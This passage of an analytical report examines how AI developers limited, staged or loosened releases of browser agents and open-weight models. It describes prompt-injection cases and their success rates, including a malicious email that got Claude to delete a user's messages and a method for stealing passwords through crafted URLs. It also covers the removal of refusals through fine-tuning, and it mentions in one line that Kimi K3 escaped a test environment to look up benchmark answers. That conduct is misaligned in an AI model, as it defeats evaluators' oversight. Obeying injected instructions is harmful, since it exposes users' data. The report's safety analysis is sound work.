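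The strict version lasted only weeks. By August the cloud browser could sign in to websites, and Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had ruled this out shortly before. OpenAI's page now describes a form that sends the user's password directly to the remote browser without showing it to the model. A second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. ChatGPT can make bookings and payments after the user confirms them.

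Hiding the password from the model is sensible but only partly solves the problem, because the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. An attacker who hijacks the agent during that time doesn't need the password. OpenAI says its safeguards don't eliminate every risk, but it doesn't give attack rates on the page or explain why it allowed in August what it had prohibited in July. It may always have planned to add sign-in once the protected form was ready, in which case the original limit existed partly because the feature was unfinished.

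It is also unclear whether the ban on bank transfers still applies. OpenAI's current page doesn't mention it, but warns that ChatGPT may restrict some actions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT can now connect to your bank account and see all your transactions* reports that ChatGPT can now see users' finances. Viewing transactions is a much smaller step than making them, but in January 2025 OpenAI had treated banking as one of the clearest cases for refusal.

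### What dots may do

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each dot works on a remote computer with its own browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI offered them first to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise customers. A dot can handle recurring work, follow up by text message, email or Slack, and delegate jobs to other agents.

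The appendix on dots in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not list everyday tasks that dots must refuse, whereas Operator had a ban on banking. Most of the limits concern permission. OpenAI wrote a confirmation policy for dots that sets out when the model must stop and get the user's approval. In a second check, called Auto-review, another model examines certain commands before they run and blocks those it considers unsafe. The older safeguards against dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks, also apply.

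OpenAI now gives the model its confirmation policy as written instructions and trains it to follow whatever policy it gets. This makes the rules easier to tighten or loosen. When testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, for example, OpenAI rewrote the policy and tested again.

As the rules changed, OpenAI went from testing whether an agent refused to move money to testing whether it spent money without permission. In workplace simulations designed to provoke errors, GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of tests with the standard confirmation policy and 6.8% without it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them in 7.4% of tests with the policy and 38.0% without it. The policy therefore made much more difference to Sol than to Astra, which had a fairly low rate even without it.

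OpenAI tested dots against malicious email by giving 100 of them 500 simulated emails each, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Because each dot handled its emails together, it is safer to treat the test as 100 trials. On that basis, the result shows only, with 95% confidence, that at least one attack would succeed against no more than about 3% of dots given such a batch. Treating every email as an independent trial would suggest that less than about 0.02% of attacks succeed.

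Other attackers succeeded more often against the underlying model, Astra. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on it with its safeguards on, across coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that dots had known vulnerabilities at launch. It went ahead because exploiting them typically required a lot of preparation, plus either advanced techniques or a user who had given the dot very broad permission.

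The longer a dot works, the more often it may exceed its instructions. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits changed along the way, often without the user saying so. Dots committed moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations in this test. But ten tasks is not many for an agent that never stops working, and the test provides little evidence about what happens after several hundred.

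### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic was more explicit about what had to improve before it expanded access. In August 2025 it gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers an extension that let Claude operate the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says the company blocked financial, adult and pirated-content sites. Users chose which sites Claude could enter, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data.

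Anthropic tested 123 prompt injections covering 29 scenarios. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. New safeguards reduced the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of browser-specific attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic said it wanted to get these percentages much closer to zero before making the extension more widely available.

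In a blog post with the same title, Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Two days earlier he had predicted that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely. He credited Anthropic with being more aware of the danger than anyone else he had seen, but doubted that ordinary users could judge the risk themselves.

Willison's objection seems right for a general release. An attacker can put the same hidden text in front of many agents with almost no effort. If 10,000 of them read it and 11.2% obey, the attacker gets 1,120 victims. However, the 11.2% rate came from the extension's "autonomous mode", in which Claude acts with little supervision and which Anthropic didn't recommend. A pilot with 1,000 volunteers also limits the number of victims, and Anthropic asked for testers without sensitive set-ups.

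The pilot shows that a developer may release a system with a known, measured flaw, though Anthropic released the extension to only a small number of people. It described browser agents as inevitable and said that other companies' versions were already emerging, which made the safety work more urgent. This reasoning is close to the deployment premise, except that Anthropic used it to justify a small test.

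Anthropic later opened access to everyone on the Max plan, citing better test results. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, it reported tests with an automated attacker that tried many known techniques and adapted its approach. The browser extension's original configuration let through 10.7% of attacks, and the new one let through 1.4%. Most of the gain came from the safeguards around the model, since the original model with the improved safeguards let through 2.0%. Anthropic still described a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk.

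The extension is now available on all paid plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* puts the attack success rate below 0.08% with Claude Opus 4.8, again on the company's own tests. In the example above, that would mean fewer than eight victims instead of 1,120. The tests have changed since the pilot, so the ratio is unreliable, but those changes probably don't explain such a large improvement.

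Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension was available before Anthropic opened financial sites to it. A March 2026 copy of *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories that Claude might block by default. Claude can now enter financial sites with the user's permission, but Anthropic strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts and holds users responsible for any purchases and transactions Claude makes.

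Anthropic has loosened confirmations too. In 2025, Claude asked the user before high-risk actions by default. In Claude Cowork, the agent product that now runs the extension's side panel on most plans, the default is "Automatically approve". Claude screens its own actions for risk and hidden instructions, proceeds with those it rates as low-risk, and stops or asks about the rest. Users can choose to approve every action instead. Automatic approval may work better than frequent questions that people learn to click through, but it relies more on a classifier that attackers will try to fool.

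### How the limits ended

| Limit | Status in late 2026 | Evidence given for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome only for 1,000 users | Lifted; all paid plans have access | Large falls in measured attack success |
| Claude blocked from financial sites | Lifted; the user must give permission | Lower attack rates overall, none for financial sites in particular |
| No memory for OpenAI's agent | Loosened in Atlas | None stated |
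| No downloads by OpenAI's agent in Atlas | Lapsed when OpenAI replaced Atlas | None stated |
| No sign-in or payments in ChatGPT's cloud browser | Lifted within months | New sign-in protections, but no attack rates |
| No bank transfers by OpenAI's agents | Unclear | None stated |
| No stock trading by Claude | Still in force | No change |
| No solving of captchas or collecting of facial images by Claude | Still in force | No change |

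The wider release of Claude for Chrome is the best example here of a restriction working as intended. Anthropic said beforehand what had to improve, measured it, and expanded access after the numbers fell. But the condition, "much closer to zero", was vague enough to describe either 1.4% or 0.08%, and only Anthropic decided when it was met.

OpenAI's limits mostly ended when it replaced the products they applied to. It folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, then replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work and Atlas with the desktop app. Each successor came with its own rules, so OpenAI never had to defend dropping the old ones in a single announcement. Its agents did become much harder to hijack over this period, so the changes may have been reasonable. But the published results describe its models in general, so outsiders can't tell which result, if any, led the company to allow a particular task.

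Better scores on prompt-injection tests could eventually justify letting Claude trade stocks, if Anthropic mainly worries that the agent will make an expensive mistake or obey a stranger. They would not justify letting it bypass captchas or collect facial images. Websites use captchas to keep automated programs out, and the people whose pictures Claude collected would usually not be its customers. These two bans protect outsiders from users' requests, so they would make sense even for an agent that never made a mistake.

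## What did API-only betas and limited previews hold back?

Claude for Chrome began with 1,000 users because Anthropic thought it was still too easy to hijack. Other limited releases of agents in 2024 and 2025 are harder to interpret because developers often didn't explain what would have to change before everyone could use them. They called these agents betas, previews or research prototypes and offered them to testers, programmers or their highest-paying subscribers.

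### Telling caution from cost and unfinished work

A developer may limit a release to find out what goes wrong while the agent can harm only a few people. It may also do so because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or because the product does not work well yet. Only the first reason counts as restraint over safety, but the announcement can look much the same in all three cases.

The best clue that a company limited a release over safety is a condition for wider release, stated in advance. In May 2025 Google announced Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer about hard problems. According to BGR's *Gemini 2.5's Huge Update*, Google let trusted testers use Deep Think but wouldn't add it to the Gemini app until it had finished its safety evaluations. That condition is about risk. A company that is short of computing power will more likely widen access when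 it has a model that needs less of it. If the product is unreliable, the company will probably wait for a better version or drop it.

How a developer chooses its first users also matters. OpenAI now approves customers individually before they can use its specialised security models, which makes sense if the worry is misuse. A high price does little to prevent misuse because criminals can pay it too. But it limits the number of users, which reduces both computing costs and the damage from mistakes, so a developer might set a high price for either reason.

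Releasing an agent only through an API can lower some risks and raise others. Programmers are more likely than ordinary users to know how to run an agent on an isolated machine, but they can also automate thousands of requests. Anthropic offered its first computer-using agent through the API, while OpenAI released its deep research agent in ChatGPT before making it available through the API.

### Anthropic's case for releasing early

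In October 2024 Anthropic released a public beta in which Claude could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, counting pixels to work out where to move the cursor, and then clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The next-best system scored 7.7%, and people usually score 70–75%. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, and in another it left its task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

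Anthropic argued that it was safer to release computer use early and start dealing with its problems than to introduce it in a much more dangerous model. Under the company's safety framework, the new model still needed only the Level 2 safeguards already in place. Future models would need Level 3 or 4 safeguards because they could contribute to catastrophes, and computer use might make those dangers worse. Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer* described the company as defending a release it had made before fully understanding how people could misuse the tool.

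One assumption behind the argument is that powerful models will get this skill anyway, so the only choice is when. That looks right, because Google showed a browsing agent within two months and OpenAI released Operator within three, too soon for either company to have started from scratch in response. Anthropic was also right that the stakes would rise, since it applied Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, seven months after the beta began.

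Another assumption is that lessons from a weak model carry over to a strong one, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic knew about prompt injection when it launched the beta and warned developers about it, yet Claude for Chrome was still easy to hijack ten months later. Attacks now succeed far less often. Experience from the beta may have helped, but the published figures don't show how much Anthropic learned from customers and how much it learned by attacking its own model.

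Anthropic also had to assume that it would learn more from a public beta than from a private trial. It said at launch that it hoped to learn from early deployments, and a large group of developers will try things that a company's own testers don't. But Google was using a small group of trusted testers at about the same time, and Anthropic itself chose a small pilot for Claude for Chrome in 2025, when the model was more capable and the users were ordinary subscribers.

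The biggest weakness of the "better now than later" argument is that it could justify releasing almost anything, since this year's model is nearly always weaker than next year's. It works only if the current model can't do much harm. Anthropic checked this and concluded that computer use mostly made it easier for Claude to apply skills it already had, which is believable given the score of 14.9%. The argument was good in October 2024, but a developer who repeated it today about a far more capable agent would need much stronger evidence that the potential harm was still small.

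Anthropic's beta held back very little. Developers could have Claude use almost any program, but with a US election approaching, Anthropic monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

Anthropic set no condition for ending the computer use beta and still used the label in its documentation for Claude 4 models. When the company brought computer use to Claude users on Macs in March 2026, 17 months after the first release, it said the feature was still early and prone to mistakes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Mac version asks permission before it accesses a new application. The beta label seems to have meant mainly that the product was unreliable, and it didn't keep developers from using the product.

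### OpenAI's computer-use model

OpenAI was more selective. On March 11, 2025, it put the model behind Operator into its API as a "research preview" for "select developers in usage tiers 3-5", which depend largely on how much a customer has spent. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) gives two reasons for caution. Operator worked in a browser that OpenAI ran, but API customers could use the model on their own operating systems, so the company did extra safety tests and added checks for prompt injection. The model was also "not yet highly reliable" at tasks on operating systems. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 72.4% for people, and OpenAI recommended human oversight.

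Spending enough money did not guarantee access. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What are criterias to access the `computer-use-preview` besides tier 3 api?*, one developer said they had reached tier 3 mainly to use the model but still couldn't. Another user guessed that OpenAI scored organisations on things like age and past usage. A hidden trust score could reflect concern about misuse, but it could equally be a way to ration a scarce preview.

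In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to the stronger o3 model but kept the API version on GPT-4o, without giving a reason. Safety doesn't explain this decision well, because the GPT-4o version had been easier to hijack in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI may have worried that developers would misuse a more capable agent, but it may equally have decided that upgrading a small preview wasn't worth the work.

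The preview lasted about a year. OpenAI's *Changelog* says the company built computer use into GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, on March 5, 2026. The entry doesn't mention selecting customers for access or requiring the feature to pass a safety test first. OpenAI then scheduled the old model to shut down on July 23, according to *Deprecation notice* (2026), a copy of its email to developers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice and advises against relying on them for critical work, so the "preview" label is partly a warning to business customers about support.

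### Project Mariner

Google's browsing agent had a similar history, but price was a much clearer barrier. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) presented Project Mariner as a research prototype for trusted testers. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on real websites, but Hassabis admitted that it was slow and not always accurate. Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* reported that the agent took nearly 12 minutes to find the contact details of four companies in Google's demonstration.

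Google also considered safety. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked the user before making a purchase. Google was still training it to follow its user rather than instructions hidden in a website. But Hassabis didn't say how safe Mariner had to be. He said only that he hoped testers' experience would help Google make such agents more widely available.

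Google later opened Mariner to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, which cost $249.99 a month. By then it had improved the agent to handle ten tasks at once, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Limiting access to this plan makes sense for an agent that is expensive to run, or as a way to sell subscriptions, but not as a way to find the safest users.

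In May 2025, Google (2025) said that trusted testers such as Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which both sell office automation, were already building with Mariner's technology through the Gemini API. It promised developers broader access that summer. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* lists four more companies with early access. Companies that automate office work are sensible testers for an agent that might click the wrong button, and they are also valuable customers.

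Google never released Mariner to everyone. It shut Mariner down on May 4, 2026, after 17 months, and moved its features into other products, including the Gemini API, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Google had already launched "auto browse" in Chrome, an agent that can open websites and shop for the user, on January 28, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google had apparently used Mariner to develop the technology and then put it where more people would use it. That is ordinary product development, so we can infer little from it about whether Google would hold back an agent that worked well but was dangerous.

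### Deep research and the missing API

Deep research is an OpenAI agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report. OpenAI released it in stages during 2025:

| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| February 2 | Pro subscribers, with up to 100 queries a month |
| February 5 | Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| February 25 | Plus subscribers |
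| April 24 | Free users, with 5 queries a month |
| June 24 | Developers, through the API |

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) called the agent "very compute intensive" and said that a cheaper version would allow much higher limits. OpenAI raised the limits in April when it released such a version, so cost explains much of this timetable. Safety also played some part. OpenAI expected to reach Plus subscribers in about a month if its safety checks continued to meet its standards. It reached them in 23 days and used that time for more testing.

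The limited release also let OpenAI ship sooner. Pro subscribers had deep research for 23 days before OpenAI published its system card, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists this among the moves that worried safety experts that spring. The agent ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *We're in Deep Research* that OpenAI had released o3 by stealth, "well before it was ready". OpenAI had tested the model before launch and rated it Medium risk, but outsiders couldn't examine the details until later.

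The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that OpenAI now publishes never mentions the API in its discussion of persuasion. It therefore doesn't support some early reports that linked the deep research agent's absence from the API to the risk that people would use it to change minds on a large scale.

OpenAI had rated deep research Medium for persuasion, and its rules at the time allowed it to deploy any model rated Medium or lower. The agent wasn't unusually persuasive either. Raters preferred its arguments to a randomly chosen human's roughly 80–90% of the time, and the other models in the comparison scored in the same range. Still, readers could easily have mistaken persuasion risk for the reason deep research was kept out of the API. OpenAI wrote that the agent was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive and subject to low usage limits, and added that it was reconsidering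 how to assess the risk. An API would let customers automate the agent, which might weaken that reassurance.

OpenAI added deep research to its API less than five months after launching it. *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* contains prices and technical details but nothing about persuasion. OpenAI had by then removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, so the release isn't evidence that it had solved the problem. The prices make cost a plausible reason for the wait, though OpenAI never publicly gave it as one. One developer in the same thread reported using about a million input tokens and a million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes) on each question. At OpenAI's list prices of $10 and $40 per million, that is about $50 a question. OpenAI also offered a smaller model at a fifth of the price.

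As a safety measure, OpenAI stopped deep research from constructing web addresses or visiting arbitrary ones, even for its highest-paying subscribers. Otherwise an attacker could hide an instruction on a web page telling the agent to open an address containing the user's password, and the attacker's server would record the password. OpenAI also trained the model to ignore hidden instructions, which reduced the success rate of attacks in its text-only tests from 1.5–4% to 0–0.5%. But those attacks tried to change the agent's answer, for example by making it recommend a particular website, so the results don't show how often an attacker could have stolen data without the block on web addresses.

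## Why have developers delayed or altered models whose weights they publish?

OpenAI could change deep research's rules after launch because the agent ran on OpenAI's own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't later ban a user or improve a filter. It also can't withdraw the model after an unexpected problem, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice.

If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can also train it to comply. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to the company's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it still did as well as before on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Other people have published "uncensored" versions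 of many open models.

Developers can't fix a mistake in a model once they have published its weights. For this reason, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 to test it, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI left hacking material out of a model's training in 2026.

### OpenAI's two delays

On March 31, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would publish an open-weight reasoning model within the year, its first open language model since GPT-2. He postponed the release in June for a reason unrelated to safety. According to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*, he said an unexpected research advance needed more time.

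He postponed it again on July 11, when the launch was planned for the following week. This time he said OpenAI had to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and didn't know how long that would take. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes him saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a head of research at OpenAI, who called the model phenomenal but said that the standard for an open release was high and that "this one can't be deprecated".

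The "indefinite" delay lasted about three weeks. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on August 5 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

### Testing the worst case

Developers had usually tested whether an open model, as released, refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues argued that this misses the main danger, because a determined attacker will change the model first. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods to try to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

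For biology, OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained the model to search the web and gave it practice questions about laboratory work. It also used o3, one of its closed models, to insert errors into published lab protocols so that gpt-oss could learn to find them. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model beat the experts' score of about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

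OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, which it had rated below its High threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and lost on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open model, with browsing. It was generally the strongest open model, also ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, but it clearly led on only one of OpenAI's four tests.

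For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a program to find hidden text, but the training barely helped. The altered model scored below o3 on every reported test, and in simulated networks no model completed an attack without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but someone searching open-source code for flaws could make them unnoticed.

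OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing open models. The researchers didn't give rival models the same malicious training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which strengthens the conclusion. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they used simple tools and fairly small training sets and didn't try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

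The altered model was also only just below the High threshold in biology. It was about as capable as o3, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in that area. A High rating would have been a serious obstacle to releasing the weights, because refusals that anyone can remove would hardly count as sufficient safeguards.

Small increases in danger can add up, so comparing a new model with those already available has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of successive GPT-2 versions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended also considering the absolute risk.

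### Was safety the real reason?

Altman attributed the June delay to a research advance, so it doesn't count as restraint over safety. Outsiders have only his word for the advance, but he had little to gain by inventing it.

Competition, rather than safety, could explain the July delay, though the evidence is mostly the timing. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that Moonshot introduced Kimi K2 in the same week. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, took the delay as a sign of how hard OpenAI found it to keep up with Chinese open models. OpenAI might have wanted to improve gpt-oss if it looked weak beside a free rival, but three weeks is not long to make a model much better. A strong rival also made gpt-oss easier to release on safety grounds, because gpt-oss would add less risk if a similar model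 was already available.

The tests are better evidence of why OpenAI delayed the release. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, so they almost certainly did some of their work during the delay. However, they had finished the SecureBio tests before Kimi K2 came out, so a good part of the safety testing was complete by the time Altman asked for more. The safety explanation is probably true, though OpenAI may also have used the time for other things.

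As with GPT-2, OpenAI lost little by waiting because it planned to give the model away, and Goldman pointed out that the company kept its most valuable technology closed. The delay is a better example of a developer making an irreversible decision carefully than of one giving up an important product. Even so, the test results suited OpenAI, and nobody knows what it would have done if they had been worse.

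### Moonshot's data removal

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. It built the model by training Kimi K3, its open-weight model from July, much more on practical tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found the model kept getting better at breaking into software as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

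To measure the effect, Moonshot also trained a version without the removal. It gave the models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint. Each model had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code on the target. Constantin (2026) reported the scores, all from Moonshot's own tests, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

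| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot published the weights in November, and anyone can download them from the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on Hugging Face.

The gap of about 12 days between the launch and the release of the weights doesn't suggest special caution, because Moonshot had planned a similar gap for K3. Such a gap can still be useful, though, as the British and American governments' AI testing institutes used K3's to examine the model before its weights came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was well below the leading models at hacking.

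### What does the removal prevent?

The removal doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3, and its 81% score is high for a model that any criminal can run in private.

The removal does even less against attackers who can choose among several flaws. Suppose an attacker needs a working exploit for any one of three recent flaws, and the model's chances on each are independent and match its test score. The attacker would get at least one exploit 99.3% of the time with the released model and 99.9% of the time with the version without the removal. The removal makes more difference against someone who has to exploit one particular flaw. It might also matter more for harder work, such as finding undisclosed flaws, but Moonshot's test didn't measure that because it gave the model a known flaw and a hint.

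Attackers could also try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. They know this could help, because Moonshot's other version scored 9.5 points higher. Wallace and colleagues gained little from having gpt-oss practice hacking, but mainly because it was a weak agent that managed its time badly and gave up too early. K3.1 Pro is far better at long tasks. But retraining its 2.8 trillion parameters would be expensive, so this approach probably suits governments and rich criminal groups more than amateurs.

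OpenAI's experience with biology is another reason to expect modest results from removing data. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. After researchers removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the halving. Halving a dataset is a weaker measure than removing it, but in both cases a generally capable model kept most of the skill.

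Moonshot's decision most clearly affected the ranking of open models. After the removal, K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test, when it would otherwise have scored almost five points above it. This fits the company's stated aim of not releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot also said the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

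If developers made it a general rule to keep open models three months behind the best closed ones, the open models' hacking ability would still grow just as fast, only three months later. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute estimates the actual gap at four to seven months.

Moonshot also had political reasons to look careful. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had attracted attention in August by escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. The Chinese proposal probably came too late to explain the removal, which Moonshot had to make during training, but the other pressures may have contributed.

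Moonshot AI seems to have lost little commercially. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Most programmers wouldn't notice a somewhat weaker ability to write exploits. Still, Moonshot trained a version that was better at hacking, withheld it and published the comparison. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison of models with and without such measures, which would be an easy way to learn how much the measures achieve.

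### Closed for safety or closed for profit

Most closed models are closed for ordinary business reasons. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without releasing the weights. Alibaba sells access to its models through its own cloud, and it would lose some of those sales if other companies could host its best one. It has published the weights of many earlier Qwen models, but withholding these shouldn't count as safety restraint without a stated danger or a test the model has to pass before release.

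The two motives are easier to separate for old models. A developer that keeps weights secret only because of the danger has little reason to continue once stronger open models appear. Safety alone therefore can't explain why OpenAI published no language model's weights for almost six years between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, and kept GPT-3 closed long after open models had overtaken it.

*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot published the model's weights under a licence that limits commercial use. Such a licence can keep a law-abiding company from building a competing service, but it won't deter someone who already plans to commit a crime.

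Anthropic is harder to classify because its safety arguments also serve its business interests. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei rejected the accusation that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition. His denial is consistent with the policy he proposed, which would require safety tests for closed models too. But Anthropic would benefit if those tests kept a free rival off the market.

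### The case against holding back

The accusation arose from an industry campaign. Kimi K3 had come close to the leading American models, and technology companies feared that the US government would restrict open weights in response. On July 24, 2026, a large group of them published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign the letter.

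The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still argue against prohibition. They say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix flaws first. Outsiders can examine an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways they can't detect. With reliance on a few closed models, one breach or failure could affect many people. If only a few companies control the best models, everyone else pays more and depends on them.

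The argument about defenders is strongest for software, where a team can fix a flaw in hours and send the fix to millions of computers. Moonshot made a version of this argument for K3.1 Pro, pointing to old code that seldom gets a security review. The argument is much weaker for biology. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

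The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is reasonable for a hosted model, since the developer can add a restriction once a problem appears. It doesn't suit open weights, because the developer can't restrict weights it has already published. The demand makes more sense if a dangerous result in a test before release counts as a demonstration.

Commercial interests are also involved. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies rent them out. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned how sincere the AI companies' support was. OpenAI and Google both signed the letter while keeping their best models closed, and it doesn't commit anyone to publishing models. None of this makes the letter's arguments wrong, and Anthropic, like the signatories, opposes a ban.

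The signatories and Anthropic disagree mainly about compulsory testing. The signatories warn against "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation overseas, while Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss suggests that such tests needn't delay a release for long, at least for a company with its staff and computers. A small laboratory would find it much harder to spend a million dollars testing attacks on its own model.

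## What do safeguards switched on before launch hold back?

Unlike a developer that publishes a model's weights, one that keeps the model on its own servers can release it and still block some uses. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with models they thought might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. In each case the company had no proof that the model was that dangerous but couldn't rule it out through testing, so it switched on stricter safeguards before launch as a precaution.

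Safeguards switched on before launch are a much milder restriction than withholding a model. Customers get the model, and most never ask for anything the safeguards block. The developer holds back only a small set of answers, so it matters how many people wanted those answers for good reasons and how easily people with bad reasons can get them anyway.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic switched on Level 3 protections before it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety framework requires them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also requires them for any model that it hasn't yet shown to be far enough below that threshold.

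The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved on tasks related to biological weapons but was still far enough below the threshold not to need the protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to protect its next top model whether or not the tests required it, partly for practice. That model, Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Reaching a conclusion from such tests takes longer as a model gets close to the threshold, and Anthropic launched Opus 4 before it had reached one. It said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. It also reported that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold, so it did not write "could not rule out" about every new model.

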